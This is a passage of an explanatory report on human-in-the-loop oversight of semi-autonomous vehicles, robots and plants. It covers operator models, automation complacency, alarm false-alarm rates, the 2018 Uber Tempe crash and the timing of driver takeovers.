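# Human-in-the-loop oversight of cyber-physical and robotic systems as a safety problem

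## Human operators in semi-autonomous systems, and why they are modelled

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and controls physical equipment, such as a car, a robot or a power grid. Many of these systems are semi-autonomous, meaning they operate without a person for part of the time or part of the task and rely on one for the rest. That person, the operator, may sit inside the machine, in a control room beside it or in another city.

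A partly automated car steers and keeps its distance on the motorway while the driver watches the road, ready to take the wheel. Delivery robots find their own way along the pavement while one person in an office monitors a dozen of them and helps any that get stuck. In a water plant, controllers hold flow, pressure and chlorine dose at set values. The operator on shift watches the screens, responds to alarms and runs the pumps by hand when a sensor or controller fails.

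In all three, the designers count on the operator to catch what the automation gets wrong, and operators sometimes miss it. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, sent a remote worker a prompt in January 2026 asking whether a stopped school bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. To predict such failures, engineers need an operator model, a mathematical or computational description that predicts what an operator will do, when, and how often they will be wrong. Without one, a safety case (the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) rests on a guess about how the operator will behave.

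### The operator's roles

In shared control, unlike manual control, the person and the machine both influence the same movement at the same time, as when a motor in the steering wheel pushes towards the middle of the lane while the driver's hands push too. In *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018) also require that either party could do the task alone under ideal circumstances. Their definition excludes simple warnings, such as a buzzer, because they help the driver to perceive but do none of the steering. It also excludes traded control, in which the person and the machine take turns.

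In supervisory control, a machine acts by itself while a person monitors it and intervenes when needed. Abbink and colleagues trace the idea to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan on controlling a distant robot, in which the person sets intermediate goals and the robot reaches some of them unaided. The water plant operator and the driver of the partly automated car are both supervisors in this sense. A takeover is a transfer of control from the automation to the person, with or without a request from the automation.

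A remote operator can have two more roles. In remote assistance, the operator gives information or advice to a machine that still controls its own movement, for instance by identifying an object in the lane or approving a manoeuvre the software proposed. In remote driving, the operator steers, brakes or accelerates directly. Writers disagree on the labels. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) found that one document used "remote management" for remote driving, monitoring and assistance, while another used it for everything except driving. The paper proposes separating remote assistance from remote driving by what the vehicle's software does with the operator's input.

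"Human in the loop" is a loose phrase for any of these arrangements, but driving researchers also use it more narrowly. A driver is in the loop when physically controlling the car and monitoring the situation, and on the loop when monitoring without controlling. A driver who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. These are degrees of engagement more than separate states, and a driver can move between them within a minute.

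Road vehicle automation is usually described by the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from the engineers' association SAE International. The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip.

| Level | What the automation does | What the person should do meanwhile |
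|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; at most warnings or brief emergency interventions | Drive |
| 1 | Steering or speed control, not both | Do the rest of the driving, supervise, intervene |
| 2 | Steering and speed control | Watch the road, supervise, intervene |
| 3 | All of the driving, under set conditions | Stay ready to take over on request or after an evident vehicle fault; no need to supervise |
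| 4 | All of the driving under set conditions, including reaching a safe stop by itself | Nothing; the person is a passenger |
| 5 | The same, wherever a typically skilled person could drive | Nothing; the person is a passenger |

Engineers call the safe stop at Levels 4 and 5 a minimal risk condition. A machine is designed to reach this state when it cannot continue safely, for example by parking at the roadside.

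The right-hand column describes expectations. SAE International states that a "role" is the one the design assigns, whatever the person does, so a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The manufacturer decides the level. A Level 2 label is therefore no evidence that anybody is watching the road. That evidence has to come from measurements of drivers.

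### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic reasons for doubting that people will perform these roles well. Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove that person from the system, but leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, often the hardest ones, and nobody has planned much support for them. The operator usually still has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.

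Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. When an experienced operator moves a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that an expert who has spent long enough monitoring a screen may have become a novice again. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process and it needs unusual handling. The operator then ought to be more skilled and less busy than average, but automation tends to produce the reverse.

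Automation can also weaken operators' knowledge, because people retrieve facts more easily if they use them often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need short-term knowledge of what the process is doing. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must suddenly take over from the automation has no time to do so and must make decisions with minimal information.

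Bainbridge cited laboratory work on vigilance to argue that even a motivated person cannot keep paying attention to a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen.

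Bainbridge matched remedies to types of failure rather than concluding that plants should go back to manual control. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For slower failures, the remedies are hands-on practice in each shift or time on a simulator, though nobody can simulate a fault that has not been anticipated. Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

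The paper's argument rests on other people's studies, and it gives no estimate of how much worse operators become. Some of the studies it cites also suggest that automation can help. In one, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but performance in a busier cockpit simulator was better with the autopilot. Automation can therefore help or hurt the operator depending on the workload, and the size of the effect needs to be measured in each system. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply the idea of irony, a solution that makes its problem worse, to human factors, the discipline that adopted it, and to its reliance on training, procedures, design and more automation.

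### Demands and failures

The arithmetic that ties the operator to safety is short. A demand is an occasion on which safety requires the operator to act correctly. If no other safeguard stands behind the operator, then

**accident rate = rate of demands × probability that the operator fails, given the conditions in which demands occur**

Ten demands a year and a failure probability of 0.02 give, on average, one accident every five years. A further safeguard, such as a relief valve, multiplies the accident rate by its own failure probability.

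Human error probability is the chance that an operator fails on one demand under stated conditions, so it is measured per demand, not per hour. *Probabilistic Model-Based Safety Analysis* (2010) formalises this rule for components in general. The model may move a component into its failed state only at a step where a demand is present, or the computed probabilities will be wrong. An operator who dozes through an hour without demands has not failed one, but is more likely to fail the next.

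In practice, analysts often give the operator a round-number probability of failure. Layer of protection analysis, a common method in the process industries, multiplies the failure probabilities of successive safeguards. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023) works through a case in which operator intervention has a failure probability of 0.1 and the resulting probability of an accident is one in ten million. If the operator actually failed half the time, an accident would be five times as likely, but the calculation would not show this.

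Using an operator's average failure rate, such as how often trained staff make mistakes over a year, can underestimate accidents when demands on the operator cluster in difficult conditions. In an invented example, a water plant operator fails on 1% of demands in calm weather and 20% in storms, when many alarms sound at once. Storms fill 5% of the hours, so the failure rate averaged over all hours is 1.95%. With ten demands a year, that average predicts about 0.2 accidents a year. But if eight of the ten demands come during storms, the expected number is 2 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.2, or 1.62, more than eight times as many.

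The same problem arises for machines with no operator. *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) lets an automated vehicle's probability of catastrophic failure per mile differ between driving conditions, and *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) extends a model of fatal accidents from one operating condition to a set of them. When there is an operator, the automation also determines which conditions the person faces. The software drives the easy motorway miles, and the person drives through roadworks and fog, so a human crash rate per mile of ordinary driving covers mostly miles that the person no longer drives.

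Automation also changes the operator, who loses practice and may be mistaken about what the machine is doing. Damm, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that several aircraft have crashed because the pilot was wrong about which state the autopilot was in. A pilot flying by hand cannot make that mistake, so no record of manual flying would contain it. Bengler, Damm and colleagues (2024), in *A References Architecture for Human Cyber Physical Systems, Part II*, argue that increasing automation makes it harder to ensure that operators still perceive what matters and understand their part in the system.

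In terms of the formula, Bainbridge argues that better automation can lower the rate of demands while raising the probability of failure. Suppose an upgrade cuts demands from 100 a year to 10, but the operator, now out of practice, fails on 20% of them instead of 2%. There are still two accidents a year. Whether a real upgrade does better depends on the new failure probability, which someone has to estimate for that system's own operators and emergencies.

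### Four kinds of operator model

Engineers and psychologists have built operator models of four broad kinds:

- **Feedback controllers** treat the person as a device that keeps correcting the gap between where the machine is and where it should be, after a short delay. They suit steering and flying by hand.
- **Decision processes** treat the person as choosing among actions under uncertainty. The standard form is the Markov decision process, a model with states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states, in which the next state depends only on the present state and the action; it is partially observable when the true state is hidden and the person has to infer it from signals.
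- **Error probabilities** give the chance of failing on one demand, which the analyst raises or lowers for conditions such as stress or a poor display, known as performance shaping factors. They slot directly into the formula above but leave out how the error comes about.
- **Cognitive simulations** are programs that imitate memory, attention and learning step by step, and produce decisions and mistakes that researchers can compare with those of people.

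Much of control engineering used none of these. *Formal Models of Human Control and Interaction with Cyber-Physical Systems*, the web page of a project led by Katia Sycara at Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, criticizes "very impoverished human models" in which the person is merely a disturbance to the system. A disturbance is an outside push, such as a gust of wind on an aircraft. The approach is attractive because engineers can sometimes prove that a controller withstands every push up to a certain size, and the proof needs no psychology. But operator errors, unlike gusts, become more likely when the display is confusing. Engineers may also be unable to prove anything if they allow for everything a person might conceivably do, and they need a reason to believe any narrower limit.

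The US National Science Foundation funded the project from 2013 to 2016. According to its funding record, CPS-VO's *Formal Models of Human Control and Interaction with Cyber-Physical Systems*, the team wanted to know whether the operator receives enough information to control the system well, how hard the system is to control for someone with ordinary mental limits, and how to find the regions where performance is poor. This was difficult because formal descriptions of human thinking are mostly incompatible with formal models of machines, so nobody could analyse the two together.

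Sycara, Lebiere and colleagues, in *Abstraction of analytical models from cognitive models of human control*, derived a simple mathematical model of human operators from a cognitive simulation. Forty-eight people recruited online each completed sixty trials with a simulated swarm of twenty robots. In each trial they chose whether the robots should gather or spread out, aiming to cover as much ground as possible. The researchers simulated people doing this task in ACT-R, a software model of human memory and thought, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. From these runs they estimated a Markov chain, which has states and probabilities of moving between them but no separate actions. It predicts the next choice from the last one, whether the last result beat expectations, and how the robots are laid out.

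When all layouts were grouped together, the chain predicted 53% of choices, barely better than chance. Sorting the layouts into 25 groups raised this to 74%, but using 289 groups raised it only to 75%. The researchers attribute that ceiling to the variability of human decisions. These percentages measure how well the chain predicted the choices of the ACT-R simulation, not directly those of the forty-eight people. The simulation followed people's rate of correct choices quite well from trial to trial, while the chain sometimes deviated from it and was less sensitive to how much better one option was than the other. The task had two options, no time pressure and no emergencies, so it was quite different from taking over a car on a motorway or handling a night of alarms in a water plant.

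## Watching automation and noticing when it fails

An operator who supervises a machine has to notice when it goes wrong. Often the machine alerts the operator with an alarm or a request to take over. In a silent failure it gives no warning, frequently because its software has not detected the problem. For example, if a car's software misclassifies a pedestrian as a stationary object, the car may drive on as smoothly as before, and only someone watching the road can notice the error.

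People are poor at watching automation for failures. Their attention fades with time, they check reliable machines less, and they lose track of what is going on when they have not been operating the system themselves. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Why monitoring breaks down

Psychologists call the ability to keep watching for rare signals vigilance. In a typical laboratory task, a person watches a dull display for occasional signals and misses more of them as the session goes on. Bainbridge's limit of about half an hour came from such work. This decline doesn't depend on trusting a machine, since it also affects people who watch a display with no automation behind it.

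An operator who has learned that automation rarely fails can become complacent, checking it less often and attending to other things. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that this harms performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, and a share that switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing its failures than those with the variable one.

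The experiment compared steady reliability with changing reliability, so it does not by itself show that a more reliable machine makes people more complacent. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) supports that claim with earlier research in which people detected fewer failures when failures were rarer. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was. The participants with three tasks had apparently shifted their attention to the two that needed it, which is fairly sensible while the routine is working.

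Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice cannot overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people act on a decision aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid gave none. This bias can affect teams as well as individuals.

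Even an operator who is watching an automated system may not understand what they see. Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied what happened when an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions using stored expert knowledge, failed during a navigation task. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, so the result is more about recovering from a failure than about noticing one. In this out-of-the-loop problem, the loss of awareness depended on how much control people had kept, and the most likely cause was a shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information.

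If passivity is the cause, one answer is to automate less. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation in a simulated control task as a way of keeping the operator involved. But automating less has drawbacks. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis. They found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. A company that judges an upgrade by routine operation will therefore see the improvement long before it discovers that operators handle failures less well.

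The individual experiments are less consistent than this average. In a published reply to David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that such data can be used to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. Findings on partly automated cars also vary. Vasta and Biondi (2025) report in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Studies also disagreed about how much more drivers looked away from the road. The experiments give good reason to expect worse monitoring in a new system, but they do not provide a number that an engineer could use in its safety case.

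### Signal detection and the cost of false alarms

Alarms meant to relieve a person who cannot keep watching often work less well than expected. Signal detection theory helps explain why, by describing how any observer, human or machine, decides whether a signal is present when the evidence is noisy.

Suppose the observer boils the evidence in each interval down to a single score. Hazards tend to produce higher scores than safe intervals, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two average scores, measured in standard deviations. The response threshold is the score above which the observer reports a hazard. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, then

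**d′ = z(share of hazards detected) − z(share of safe intervals with a false alarm)**

where z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms, but only higher sensitivity can reduce both.

Distinguishing sensitivity from threshold helps to diagnose why a person misses failures. A tired operator who can no longer tell a faulty reading from a normal one has lost sensitivity, and a clearer display may help. An operator who sees the odd reading but waits for stronger evidence, because such readings have always proved harmless, has raised their threshold. Signal detection theory also assumes that the observer is looking, so it can't explain the misses of a complacent operator who never checks the gauge.

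Now take an alarm that catches 95% of hazards and sounds in 5% of safe intervals. Its d′ is about 3.3, which is high. Hazards occur in 1 of every 1,000 intervals. Over 100,000 intervals the results are:

| | Hazard | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| Alarm stays silent | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or 1.9%. The alarm is accurate, but there are so many safe intervals that false alarms in 5% of them far outnumber the real alarms. An operator who investigates fifty alarms may well find no hazards, and ignoring alarms then becomes a reasonable habit.

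Ignoring an alarm may still be the wrong decision. The chance of a hazard is 0.1% before an alarm and 1.9% after one, so checking is worthwhile if missing a hazard is more than about 54 times as bad as having to check. Most people would glance at the road if they weighed those odds. But habits form from what usually happens, and most alarms are false. If the operator comes to answer only one alarm in five, the alarm and the operator together catch 19% of hazards, instead of the 95% they would catch if the operator answered every alarm.

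A higher threshold would make the alarm more believable, but it would miss more hazards. At the same sensitivity (d′ = 3.3), cutting false alarms from 5% of safe intervals to 0.1% would make about 37% of alarms real, but the alarm would catch only 58% of hazards. To make half the alarms real and still catch 95% of hazards, engineers would have to raise d′ to about 4.75 with better sensors or software.

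In theory, the cheapest policy is to sound the alarm whenever

**(probability of this evidence if there is a hazard ÷ probability of this evidence if there is none) > (probability of no hazard ÷ probability of a hazard) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)**

The original alarm sounds whenever the left side exceeds 1. That threshold is best if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, which is plausible when a miss means a collision and a false alarm means a needless beep. But the formula uses a fixed value for the harm of a false alarm, and each one also makes the operator a little less likely to respond to the next alarm. Designers often overlook how rare hazards are when they choose a threshold. In industrial plants, many alarms can also go off at once, which is called an alarm flood, and operators then have to work out which one matters.

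### The Uber crash in Tempe

A false alarm could make Uber's self-driving test cars brake violently, so the company's engineers made the software hold back and relied on the person in the driver's seat.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a modified Volvo that had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

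| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, with no alert | Looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
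| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Facing the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes over | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them. The failure was silent for most of the 5.6 seconds. Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it was concerned about false alarms. Even after the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not to make it less severe.

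According to the NTSB, Uber assumed that in such cases an attentive operator would recognise the hazard and take control in time. The investigators found that an attentive person would have had 2 to 4 seconds to detect Herzberg and begin a response that prevented the crash (the next section covers how quickly people can take over). The operator was streaming a television show throughout the trip and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The longest of these looks lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash.

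The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash, but called the long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and listed Uber's lack of measures against it as a contributing cause. The operator had already completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber forbade phones and told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel, yet it caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018.

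We can't calculate a failure rate from those 18 cases because supervisors usually looked at the recordings only after someone had reported a possible violation, and Uber kept no record of checks that found nothing. The company had a camera pointed at every operator and could have measured how often they looked away, but it tested on public roads without doing so.

Uber had also removed safeguards. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, after a new tablet made it easier to log unusual events. According to Fortune (2019), other developers, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement, its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and slowed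 the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so real results might have been worse. With the second operator gone and Volvo's systems off, a single operator was the main protection against errors that Uber knew its software would make.

### Watching the operator

After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car and installed a camera system that monitors the driver's gaze. If the driver looks away from the road for several seconds, the system immediately alerts the driver and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB concluded that these changes begin to address the problem, but it gave no data on how much they improved attention or whether any improvement lasted. After a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the NTSB had already asked six makers of Level 2 cars to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers are engaged.

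One reason for optimism about gaze monitors is that inattention is much more common than hazards. If a monitor as accurate as the alarm above watched an operator who looks away 34% of the time, about 91% of its warnings would be correct, compared with 1.9% for the hazard alarm. The operator would have much less reason to dismiss them. If the monitor reduced the time spent looking away to 2%, only 28% of its warnings would be correct, and they might start to irritate the operator. A gaze monitor can get a driver to look up from a phone, but it measures only where the eyes point, not whether the driver understands the scene.

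A second operator may help less than you would expect from multiplying the two people's miss rates. If each independently misses 20% of failures, both will miss only 4%. But two people in the same car have seen the same software perform well, and may both relax for that reason. Automation bias has been found to affect teams too, which is a reason not to treat their misses as independent.

### Displays and touch feedback

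Another approach is to show the operator what the machine has detected and what it plans to do. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers in a simulator. One group saw coloured boxes on the windscreen around objects the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path, a third saw both and a fourth saw neither. Each driver met six silent failures in a single drive. During a failure, the hazard had no box around it or the planned path ran through it, so the display gave an observant driver a clue.

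Drivers failed to take over in 32 of the 218 events analyzed (about 15%). The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they succeeded (p = 0.2). But with only 12 drivers per display, the experiment had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so the result does not rule out a benefit from the displays. An earlier study cited by Wang and colleagues found that projecting the planned path on the windscreen improved takeovers in silent failures.

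The evidence for the displays in this experiment is indirect. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, on ratings that averaged 5.2 and went up to 7. Drivers with higher ratings took over successfully more often. The resulting indirect effects on success were statistically significant for all three displays but small, at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 of a standard deviation. They are also hard to interpret because drivers rated themselves after each event. A driver who has just avoided a pedestrian may feel more aware as a result, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

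Trust rose much more, by about 16 points when the display showed the planned path and by 21 when it showed the path and the boxes together, on a scale where answers ran from 0 to 91. These drivers trusted the car more even though it was failing repeatedly, and they were not significantly better at catching the failures. Such a display might encourage complacency over months of ordinary driving, but a single drive cannot test this. The drivers had also practised a silent failure beforehand and then met six in quick succession, so they had good reason to stay alert. A driver who has not seen a silent failure for a year would probably miss more than 15% of them.

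Darkness had a clearer effect than any display. At night, drivers took over less often and later than they did during the day. Wang and colleagues describe a "night-time vigilance effect" in which drivers were more aware in the dark, but their results show slightly lower awareness ratings at night.

Touch signals could in principle alert an operator who is looking at something else. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors on 18 students and research staff. Participants monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone while up to three other vehicles or drones converged on each. The position of each vibration on the body indicated the direction of a hazard. Participants used the camera views alone, the vest alone with the screens off, or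 both.

Participants rated their situation awareness higher with the vest, by 0.77 of a standard deviation when it replaced the screens and 0.80 when it supplemented them. That is a large effect by the usual conventions, and perceived workload did not rise significantly. But these are again self-ratings. Participants also reported how many hazards there were and where they came from, but the paper does not give the accuracy of those reports, so the vest may have made people more confident without making them more aware. All the trials took place in one session of up to two hours, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last through a month of shifts.

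The experiment also did not test the hardest part of monitoring, which is noticing a rare event unprompted. A tone announced every hazard, and participants had unlimited time to respond. The simulator also always had the location of every hazard. In a silent failure like the one in Tempe, the software does not recognise the hazard, so it cannot send a warning to the vest.

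## Taking back control of a vehicle

A driver who hears a request to take over, or notices a hazard unprompted, still has to get the car safely past the hazard. This takes several partly overlapping steps.

| Step | What the driver does | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Registers the request or the hazard | Little directly |
| Look | Moves the eyes from a phone or book to the road | Time until the eyes reach the road |
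| Understand | Works out what is ahead, alongside and behind | Only hints, from eye movements and questionnaires |
| Decide | Chooses to brake, steer or both | Nothing directly |
| Act | Presses the brake or turns the wheel | Time until the first input |
| Stabilise | Brings speed and lane position under control | Swerving, harsh braking, closest approach to other vehicles |

Takeover time usually means the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, some stop timing when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, typically more than 2 degrees of steering or 10% of brake pedal travel. Two studies cited in the review found that the time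 drivers need to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes between situations, perhaps because this part is nearly a reflex. If so, most of the variation in takeover time comes from understanding the situation and deciding what to do, which researchers cannot observe directly.

Stabilising the vehicle can take much longer than the steps before it. *DeepTake* (Pakdamanian, Sheng and colleagues, 2021) mentions an earlier finding that drivers needed 40 seconds to do this.

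A quick takeover can also end in a crash. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator driver who braked about one second after the request, faster than most. The driver then moved into the next lane to avoid roadworks and, 9.4 seconds after taking over, collided with a car coming from behind.

The speed and quality of a takeover may depend on different things. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) analysed 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers, who had seven seconds to avoid a crash scene ahead. Drivers with better situation awareness responded faster, but the quality of the manoeuvre depended more on spare capacity, meaning how far a driver's ability exceeds what the situation demands. The measures of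 situation awareness and spare capacity came partly from drivers' own ratings after each takeover, which the outcome may have influenced.

### Why an average takeover time misleads

The largest summary of takeover times is a meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Drivers took over sooner, on average, when:

- the situation was more urgent;
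- they were not holding a device or doing another task that needed their eyes;
- they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment;
- the request came as a sound or vibration, rather than only as a visual message or not at all.

Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds across the experimental conditions, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Age had no consistent effect.

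The longest of these times is an outlier. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) reused the data in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* and found no other condition above 8.7 seconds. The outlier appears to be from an experiment that Pakdamanian and colleagues also cite, in which the request came with a countdown. Drivers who can see that they have plenty of time have no reason to hurry. Even without a countdown, each extra second of warning lengthens takeover time by 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, according to earlier meta-analyses that Ayoub and colleagues summarise. Takeover times therefore need careful interpretation, because they reflect drivers' choices as well as their abilities.

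The situation on the road can affect a takeover more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In one experiment from Liang, Calvert and van Lint's review, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation in light traffic raised the average only to 2.76 seconds. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the type of hazard affected takeovers more than a secondary task did. Drivers' manoeuvres were longer and more variable when a pedestrian appeared than when they came upon a crash. The secondary tasks were a conversation and a memory exercise, so the result does not show that holding a phone is harmless.

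These averages hide differences between individuals. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, cite a study by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-critical takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Takeover times are usually skewed this way, with many quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. The person who took 25.7 seconds was in no danger and might have been much faster in an emergency, but we cannot tell from this study how much faster.

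For safety, what matters is the tail of the distribution:

**probability of a late takeover = share of takeover times longer than (time available − time the manoeuvre needs)**

Suppose a car gives the driver seven seconds' warning of an obstacle and steering around it takes two seconds, so the driver must take over within five. In one hypothetical group of 100 drivers, everyone takes over within two to four seconds, and the average is three. In another, 95 drivers take 2.5 seconds and five take 12.5 seconds, which also averages three. Nobody in the first group is late, but 5% of the second group are. That 5% is a human error probability, which the average does not show. As Martens and Zhang (2020) write in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, "Collisions are outliers" in the distribution of takeover times.

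Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds of warning. Liang and colleagues list studies that recommended 5 to 15 seconds, and calculate that these recommendations exceeded the average takeover time by about six seconds. A longer warning gives slow drivers more time to respond, but a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. The review therefore proposes that the car predict the takeover time for each driver and situation, and set the warning to that time plus a buffer.

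### Evidence accumulation and looming

In evidence accumulation models, the driver gathers evidence of danger until there is enough to act on. In a review cited by Wang and Zhou, McDonald and colleagues judged these models the most promising account of how drivers come to respond in a takeover. They also concluded that drivers respond to takeovers much as they do to emergencies in manual driving.

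In a simple version, evidence starts at zero and changes in each short time step:

**change in evidence = (k × looming − m) × length of the step + random noise**

The driver acts when the evidence reaches a threshold. Here k is the driver's sensitivity, and m is a constant that stops very weak signals from building up.

Looming is how fast an object ahead appears to expand, relative to its current apparent size. A car of width w at distance s fills an angle of about w/s. If the gap closes at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of wv/s². Dividing the growth by the angle gives

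**looming = v / s = closing speed ÷ gap**

Looming doesn't depend on the object's width, so a driver can judge the urgency without knowing how big the object is. It is the reciprocal of time to collision, the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. If a car is 20 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second, the looming is 0.25 per second and the time to collision is four seconds.

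An example with a starting gap of 50 metres, k = 1, m = 0, no noise and a threshold of 0.5 shows how the speed of approach affects the response. Looming added up over time equals ln(50 ÷ current gap), which reaches 0.5 when the gap has shrunk to 30.3 metres.

| Closing speed | Driver responds after | Time to collision at that moment | Braking needed to avoid impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 3.9 s | 6.1 s | 0.4 m/s² |
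| 10 m/s | 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 1.6 m/s² |

In the faster approach, the driver responds in half the time, as in the experiments where urgent situations made drivers react faster. But the driver then has half as long until impact and must brake four times as hard. A short reaction time can therefore indicate a dangerous situation rather than an alert driver.

The noise term helps explain the long tail. If the input is constant, the average response time is inversely proportional to the strength of the evidence, but the standard deviation grows faster as the evidence weakens. Halving the strength doubles the average and multiplies the standard deviation by about 2.8. This fits the meta-analysis, in which takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was slower, though other models could produce the same pattern.

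The simple version assumes the driver is looking at the road. A driver reading a book sees almost no looming, so a full model of a takeover also has to predict when the driver will look up.

### Takeovers on real roads

Most experiments measure how long drivers take to resume control after a request, but drivers of Level 2 cars often take over without one. Wang and Zhou built ADAS-TO to study such takeovers in ordinary traffic. It contains 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers and 99 car models, with data from the cars' sensors and controls. Each clip lasts 20 seconds and is centred on the moment the driver assistance switched off.

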